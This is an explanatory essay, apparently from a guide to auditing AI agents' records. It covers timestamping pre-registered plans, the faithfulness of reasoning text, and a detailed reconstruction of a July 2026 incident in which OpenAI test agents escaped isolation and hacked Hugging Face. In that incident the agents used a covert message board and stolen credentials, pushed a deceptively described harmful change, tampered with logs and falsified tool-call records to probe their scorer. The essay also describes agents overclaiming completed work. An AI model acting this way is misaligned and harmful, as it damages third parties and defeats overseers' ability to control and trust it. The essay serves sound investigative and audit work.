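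Receipts have an advantage over links in an agent's notes because they refer to text the agent retrieved in this run. In Nakayashiki's test, each agent inherited six notes from earlier sessions, all with working links to archived records, and could open only two of the records before making a business decision. One note advised against an action, and in the main run agents opened the record behind it about 20% of the time. When a newer record had withdrawn the advice, 77% of decisions still followed the outdated note. An auditor can use the log of opened records to see whether the agent checked a note's source, which the link alone doesn't show.

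### Proving that the plan came first

Nakayashiki's study is also a good example of how to document a plan. Before the main run, the author put the hypotheses, prompts, scoring rules and analysis script into a package and listed the digests of its files in a manifest with 23 entries. The sequence on 25 August 2026 was:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 23:05:06 | Author submits the manifest to OpenTimestamps | The timestamping servers |
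| 23:06:19 | Author commits a record that names the manifest's digest | The author's version history |
| 23:06:42 | Program writes the first episode that counts | The author's computer |
| Later | OpenTimestamps proof reaches two Bitcoin blocks | Anyone with a copy of the blockchain |
| After the runs | Author deposits the full package in a public registry | The registry |

Later, all 23 files in the deposited package matched the manifest. The plan therefore existed, in exactly this form, no later than the timestamp.

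The timestamp shows only that the plan existed by a certain time. The experiment's recorded start, 96 seconds later, comes from Nakayashiki's own computer. A dishonest researcher could have run the whole experiment on 24 August, written hypotheses to fit the results, timestamped them the next evening and then changed the dates in the result files, and the timestamp would still be valid. Nothing suggests that Nakayashiki did this.

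Even the 96 seconds depend on the timestamping servers' clocks. A new Bitcoin block appears about every ten minutes, so the first block containing the proof may well come after the first episode. Someone who trusts only the blockchain may then be unable to show that the plan came first, even if the experiment's start time is correct.

To close this gap, the auditor needs evidence that the experiment did not begin earlier. One source is a log whose clock the researcher can't change, such as the model provider's. If the provider recorded the first call with these prompts at 23:06:42, the order is clear, as long as the researcher didn't also run the experiment through another account.

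The other way is to build the experiment around a value that nobody could have known earlier. Suppose the plan's digest is in Bitcoin block $n$, and the plan requires the program to use the digest of block $n+6$ as the starting value for its random choices. Those choices determine the order of the notes in each prompt. This gives a chain of causes:

$$\text{plan} \to \text{block } n \to \text{block } n+6 \to \text{prompts} \to \text{answers}$$

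Each step depends on the one before it, so the answers must have come after the plan, whatever any clock showed. The same causal reasoning places a request before its response.

The value has to affect the results. If the researcher only copied a block's digest into the first line of the result file, that would show the line was written after the block appeared, but the answers below it could be a week old. The random choices must also leave traces in the answers, such as a model's reference to the third note in the list.

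For a corrected version of one run, Nakayashiki deposited the full package, including 900 random starting values, before the first episode. Depositing the values first prevents a researcher from trying several sets and keeping the best one. But the researcher knows the values in advance, so they can't prove that the run started after the deposit. A plan that fixes the rule in advance and takes the value from a future block prevents this selection and also proves that the run started after that block.

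Two gaps remain even then. A researcher can timestamp ten different plans and later publish the one that fits the results, since a digest doesn't reveal the contents of its file. Publishing the plan itself before the experiment makes this harder. Nakayashiki did so for the corrected run and for four experiments added after it, but not for the original runs. Trial runs before the plan also stay hidden unless the researcher reports them. Nakayashiki discloses a 48-episode pilot that came 58 seconds before the manifest.

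### What the records leave open

An auditor who has checked all five claims still doesn't know whether the information the tools returned was true. In one of Fujimura's studies, the agent used farmers' crop declarations both as the truth and as the labels for checking it. The records can show that the agent copied the declarations correctly, but not what was growing in the fields.

The records also don't show whether the work was good. Fujimura's reviewer gave all five drafts the top score for verifiability, but only two or three points out of five for novelty. Two other models reviewed the final papers, and in 19 of their 20 reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. No human evaluation exists yet. Nakayashiki's plan was timestamped with a mistake in it. In one scenario, a contract was to expire in three days, although a new supplier needed six weeks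 to start.

The hardest question to answer is why an agent acted as it did. When an agent falsely reports that its review was complete, a customer will want to know whether it lost track or meant to deceive. Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition of overclaiming, so an agent overclaims whenever its report contradicts its own record.

Even if the harness kept the model's reasoning text, an auditor may not find the model's motive there. Researchers test how far such text can be trusted by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

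Some of the evidence is positive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work that found reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but notes that a model can appear faithful and still leave out key factors.

An auditor should therefore treat incriminating reasoning text as a serious lead, but its absence doesn't clear the agent. If an agent wrote "nobody will check the last twelve files" before claiming to have read them, the auditor should look for actions that fit that remark.

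Experiments can show what influences a model's behaviour without relying on the model's explanation. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning in the note with neutral text, agents opened the note's source record in 67% of cases instead of 20%, so the wording evidently influenced which records they opened. This result describes a tendency across hundreds of runs, and Nakayashiki doesn't claim to know why the agents choose as they do. An auditor can't use the result to determine why one agent skipped a particular record.

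## The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, three investigators tried to reconstruct several days of activity by about 1,200 agents, some of which had tried to change the records of what they had done.

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program and one specified vulnerability, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret value. By OpenAI's account, the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but from 8 July they left one another messages on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and some reached the internet through that server. There they found exposed login credentials of users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging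 Face's systems to take control of parts of its production servers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

On 26 August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a reconstruction of what the agents had done, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that couldn't be solved. An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be exploited in the intended way.

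### What the investigators could see

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms on 29 July. The investigators would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI set the period to be examined at 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how much damage the agents did, and how well OpenAI had investigated. It also excluded a later stage, up to 19 July, in which agents broke further into OpenAI's systems.

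The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the report paraphrases other passages. In return, the report opens with a statement on whether the investigators consider any of the unexplained deletions important, and they say they don't.

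About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The investigators couldn't query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators therefore couldn't test what the model would have done under other conditions. The lack of access mattered less for the timeline, because a new run in August could not have established what an agent did in July.

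The agreement originally provided for two days at OpenAI's offices, but the total rose to six because the investigators kept reporting gaps in their data.

| Visit | Data | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Little with confidence, since they didn't know how OpenAI had selected the data |
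| 5 and 6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15 and 16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a simple search, partly overlapping with the earlier ones | The transcripts covered most of what happened on the board |

### From 20 million entries to 70,000 messages

The agents had no messaging program. They created directories in Artifactory's cache and used the directory names as messages. OpenAI's copy of this part of the cache contained about 20 million files and directories. Around 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", a convention the agents came up with to put messages at the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million and concluded that they weren't deliberate messages.

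Most of the 1.2 million entries weren't separate messages either. A directory name can hold only a short text, so agents sharing a file cut it into pieces and posted each piece as an entry. The investigators used search patterns to assign 1,048,169 entries to 5,855 files, about 179 per file, and decoded 4,489 of the files. They counted roughly 63,000 messages among the rest. The message categories in their table add up to about 70,700, perhaps because the lower figure excludes automatic log entries or repeats. By either count, treating every entry as a message would have overstated the number of messages by a factor of more than fifteen.

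OpenAI selected the early transcripts by looking for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains. For the last visit, it used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the name of the message board's directory followed by "zz". This gave 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the earlier set, there were about 1,300 transcripts, all including the agents' reasoning text.

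Outsiders can understand and repeat the later rule, which is a big advantage over a hand-picked set. But the rule would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The earlier selection may have included some such agents, but nobody knows how many there were.

### Working out when each action happened

Every entry in the ticket company's logs had a time, although the clocks disagreed. These transcripts had only an approximate start and end time, sometimes days apart, with thousands of undated actions in between. OpenAI said it couldn't determine when each action happened with the time and computing power available.

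However, the agents had often seen the time while they worked. An agent might run a command that prints the date, or receive a web page with a header that gives the time the server sent it. An AI agent working for the investigators wrote a program that collected these times and discarded any that didn't fit the order of the transcript or fell outside its start and end. Many of the times were in the transcript only because the agents had internet access they weren't meant to have.

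Between two such fixed points, the program spread the actions evenly. If message number $a$ in the transcript has the known time $t_a$, and message $b$ has the time $t_b$, then the estimate for a message $k$ between them is

$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a).$$

Suppose message 200 is timestamped 14:00 and message 260 is timestamped 14:30. Message 230 is halfway between them, so the program estimates its time as 14:15, which assumes that every step took 30 seconds. If the step after message 210 was a download that took 20 minutes, the other 59 steps shared the remaining ten minutes, and message 230 came at about 14:25, ten minutes later than the estimate. The message certainly fell between 14:00 and 14:30, so an auditor who needs to prove the order of events should use that interval rather than the estimate.

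If at least four nearby fixed points lay close to a straight line, the program extended that line to estimate times before the first fixed point or after the last. Otherwise, it used the transcript's approximate start or end. OpenAI removed the description of how the method handled restarts, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the method.

To test the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, nine in ten estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. As Wijk and colleagues point out, these figures make the method look more accurate than it is. Known times tend to cluster, so most tests had close neighbours. The test also provides little evidence of accuracy at the start and end of a transcript, where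 there is a neighbour on only one side.

Another weakness of the test is that the hidden time and its neighbours came from the same kind of source. If an agent's clock had been an hour slow, they would all have been an hour slow and the test would not have revealed the error. So the investigators asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, ten fixed points and ten in between. The fixed points were right to within a few seconds, which makes a general clock problem unlikely. The estimates in between were right to within a few minutes.

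All ten estimates checked were correct, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all estimates had been badly wrong, a random sample of ten would still have included none of them about 6% of the time. This uncertainty hardly affects the main sequence of events. One agent posted the Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, and another first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of 11 July, so an error of several minutes can't reverse their order. The uncertainty matters much more when working out which agents influenced others. In one case an agent announced a risky plan on the board and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. An estimate from a transcript could easily be off by more than that, so an auditor would need the creation times of the board entries to find out whether anyone could have read the announcement in time.

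### Who wrote which message

Agents put made-up names on their messages, such as PHASEONE10841, but the board didn't check them, so any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, agents using 19 names had published keys and signed 429 messages. A signature linked a message to the key posted under that name, but nothing linked the key to a particular run. Nearly all the other messages were unsigned.

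At first, the investigators were unsure whether a name always referred to the same agent. They also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their last visit that it was part of an agent's name. They settled such questions by searching the transcripts for the tool call that had created the directory with each message's text. The transcript containing that call belongs to the message's author, whatever name the message uses. In the large set, they could do this for almost any message, and they found that a name usually referred to one agent.

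The investigators traced who read the agents' messages as well as who wrote them. In each stretch of a transcript, a model picked out up to five important messages that the agent had written and ten that it had read and reacted to. A program then matched messages that one agent wrote with the places where others read them, to show how ideas spread. For example, one agent set up a directory as a personal inbox. Another inspected a similar inbox and then copied the pattern, giving the same reason in its reasoning text.

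This matching produced about 110,000 apparently different messages, far more than the board contained. The investigators attribute some of the excess to double counting and more of it to messages that agents tried to post but couldn't, for instance because they were too long. That explanation is plausible, but somebody may also have deleted messages that appear in a transcript and not on the board. The two-way reconciliation described earlier would distinguish deleted messages from failed ones if the auditor looked only at posts that the server had confirmed.

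### How much was missing

Tracing also gave the investigators a way to estimate how much of the board's activity their transcripts covered. If a message's author appears in none of the transcripts, a transcript is missing. The estimate is the share of randomly chosen messages that can be traced.

On their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they traced only three of those to their authors. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six. It also drew a sample of 2,000 messages, narrowed it to about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those. Because the search had missed some authors, OpenAI estimated the true coverage at roughly 30%.

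How far can such a sample be off by chance? A common answer is the Wilson interval. For a share $\hat p$ found in a sample of size $n$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ gives an interval that contains the true share in about 95% of samples. For three out of fifteen, $\hat p$ is 0.2 and $n$ is 15. The middle of the interval is then 0.26 and the distance to each limit is 0.19, so the interval runs from 7% to 45%. The investigators published only the counts and shares, but the same calculation works for all of them:

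| Transcripts and search | Traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 transcripts, investigators' search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7 to 45% |
| Same transcripts and messages, OpenAI's search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20 to 64% |
| Same transcripts, OpenAI's larger sample | 25% of about 300 | 25% | 20 to 30% |
| About 1,300 transcripts, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86 to 97% |
| About 1,300 transcripts, author found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95 to 100% |

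A result of three out of fifteen meant that the transcripts could have covered anywhere from one in fourteen attack messages to nearly half. The investigators correctly concluded that they had a minority of the activity, but the numbers barely supported this. After OpenAI identified what had written three more of the messages, the upper end of that range rose to 64%, so the fifteen messages no longer ruled out a majority, and it took the sample of 300 to settle the question.

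The second row also shows an error that no interval includes. The estimate doubled from the first row to the second because somebody searched harder, not because the messages or transcripts changed. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but a search that overlooks a fifth of the authors will overlook about a fifth of them in a sample of any size.

On 3 August, the investigators proposed that OpenAI collect a more complete set of transcripts, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing ones because collecting more would take a lot of time. The later estimate, from the tests, that coverage was about 30% led OpenAI to collect the larger set and invite the investigators back. An auditor with such an estimate has a stronger case for requesting more data than one who can only say that the data "may be incomplete".

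With the larger set, they repeated the test on 100 new messages of all kinds and told an AI agent to keep trying when a search failed. The agent found the exact tool call for 93 messages. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action. Three of these six appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after the author's transcript broke off, and two fell in periods whose records a restart had erased. The remaining message had no identifiable author. The rows of the published table add up to 101, so one message probably appears twice.

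Wijk and colleagues conclude from this that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. They also conclude that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the board activity, since many transcripts have gaps. The first conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample supports by itself, because the lower confidence limit for 99 out of 100 is 94.6%.

The test also samples messages rather than agents, so agents that posted more often count for more, and an agent that read the board without posting doesn't count at all. The last sample covered every topic, so perhaps only about fifteen of its messages concerned Hugging Face, as in the earlier sample. Both the board and the transcripts came from OpenAI, and if a message and its author's transcript had both been missing, the test wouldn't have detected the gap.

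### Records within the agents' reach

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that Artifactory ran on, and could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators searched the transcripts for attempts to do this and found some, but none that succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, partly because agents had little reason to. However, they had no transcripts from the days just before the copy, when changing the board would have been easiest. A digest of the board from 13 July, held outside the research network, would have shown whether agents had changed it.

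Messages from before July are also missing. After agents first gained administrator rights over Artifactory, OpenAI moved to a fresh installation on 6 July, which had none of the old messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old installation's storage, so the messages may still exist, but the investigators saw only one transcript from that period.

When an agent's container (the closed-off environment it works in) restarted from an earlier state, the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it were lost, but anything the agent had posted stayed on the board. The two messages in the sample that were missing from the transcripts for this reason came from the same agent, which later noted in its reasoning that it had found messages it had evidently written but didn't remember sending. The investigators estimate that restarts erased 3 to 4% of what these agents did after discovering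 the board. Their first calculation gave 7.5%, which they consider too high, but OpenAI removed their explanation, so readers can't check the lower figure.

About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of tool calls. The investigators judged all of these to be small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler cases.

Many agents edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts because a separate mechanism outside the containers recorded them. Up to 13 July, the investigators found no case in which an agent altered earlier entries in the real transcript.

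### Leaving the reading to AI agents

Most transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If the average was five million, the total was 6.5 billion. Three people could not read that much in six days, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised the speed limit for these agents from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. At the assumed average length, this cut the time for one pass through the transcripts from about two hours and 40 minutes to about 16 minutes.

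The investigators made twelve such passes, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deleting messages or deceiving humans. The model listed the relevant entries, explained each and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote a summary. The summaries came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators say they didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from at least two of the passes.

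The investigators report several mistakes in their AI-assisted analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented several differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real, and none of those agents had alerted anyone. It is harder to know how many cases a search missed. A person would have to read a random sample of the passages that the model did not flag, which is slow because the transcripts are long and obscure.

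The tone of the summaries was a less obvious problem. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The agent that summarised this episode didn't clearly describe it as malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the episode, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

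GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have recognised a lie, and that reading about agents helping one another could have encouraged it to do the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, the other model they name, sorted messages by topic and comes from the same family. Having another developer's model check the most important findings would have been an obvious precaution, if the terms allowed it.

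How much this matters depends on the finding. When an agent reports that a certain tool call created a certain message, a person can look up the call in a minute. Anyone with the data can rerun the search patterns that produced the counts of messages and files. The attacking agents' motives are harder to check. The investigators had a model label why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, and they write that they had no time to check the labels carefully.

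### Three accounts of the same days

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, against 91 for the METR and Redwood report. The two are not independent witnesses. OpenAI drew on the outside investigation, both reports rely on OpenAI's records, and the investigators neither saw OpenAI's text beforehand nor checked its claims. They also cover different ground:

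| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First messages between agents | Outside the agreed period, apart from one transcript of 26 June | 12 May, during training |
| Hugging Face credentials posted on 10 July | Two working ones | 14, from a public dataset |
| Extent of the break-in | Not part of the investigation | Code run on 41 production workers, four private code repositories downloaded |
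| Early warnings | Not part of the investigation | Alert on 27 June; staff on call advised that stopping the test wasn't required |

The two reports give different numbers of credentials, two and 14, and neither explains why. Perhaps only two of the 14 worked, but OpenAI writes that before posting the credentials, the agent had confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face's platform. The investigators' AI reader may instead have picked out two from a longer list. Someone with the transcript could check this quickly.

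The accounts also differ over motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the theft of solutions as the goal. The agents' reasoning text suggests that they mainly wanted to learn about the scoring. They had already worked out how to compute the secret values within hours, but they wrongly believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the value in an unintended way. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how that program worked. Of the 100 agents in the busiest hour, the model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other runs. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records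 as the main motive for about 30. Many quotations support this ranking, but given how the labels were produced, it is plausible rather than established.

Hugging Face's records are the only ones that neither OpenAI nor its agents wrote. Its forensic analysis, as The Decoder summarises it, counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. That figure can't be compared with the 700 agents or 70,000 messages, because it counts actions. The details that appear in both companies' records are more useful. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its break-in, and that its own investigation had turned up both OpenAI's server name and the same outside account. The two companies then realised that they were investigating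 the same event. Their records also agree on when the attack ended. Hugging Face reports cutting off access on 13 July, and in that day's transcripts agents report that their credentials no longer work.

Wijk and colleagues used Hugging Face's timeline for technical details but not for their estimate of completeness. Matching the 17,600 actions with tool calls in the transcripts would have been a stronger test, because it would also have exposed attackers that never used the message board.

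OpenAI later added dated updates to the top of its first disclosure, published on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a summary on a personal blog, lists several additions from the following weeks: agents had used four accounts on outside services, incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular were separate from the attack, and OpenAI's next model, Astra, wasn't involved. The August report adds that on 19 July, agents running on another model in Astra's family regained administrator access to Artifactory with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI doesn't count this as part of the attack on Hugging Face.

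### The argument over access

Shortly before the investigation began, METR had published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. Compared with the list in The Decoder's summary, the investigators got about half of what METR had asked for:

| METR's proposal | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
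| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them nearly complete |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Excluded |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Excluded |

Some readers of the report argued that this wasn't enough to call the investigation independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, could delete passages, and will decide whether to invite anyone next time. The critics also objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate its own conduct, and thought the investigators should have seen the first weeks of cooperation between agents, when the habit formed.

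The investigators concede part of this in their report. They write that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their claims about the questions they had agreed to answer, and they praise OpenAI for supplying more data than it first offered.

The critics' objections are strongest on the questions that the report doesn't address, above all how the behaviour arose and why OpenAI missed the warnings in June. They are weaker on the sequence of events from 8 to 13 July, because there the investigators measured the gaps in their own reconstruction, published the bad early result along with the good later one, and got better data as a result.

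Even so, outsiders can't check the sequence against the data, because OpenAI hasn't released it to them. A company in this position could at least compute a digest of the board copy and of every transcript on the day it collects them, and let the investigators publish the digests. A regulator or court that later obtained the files could then check that they hadn't changed since that day.
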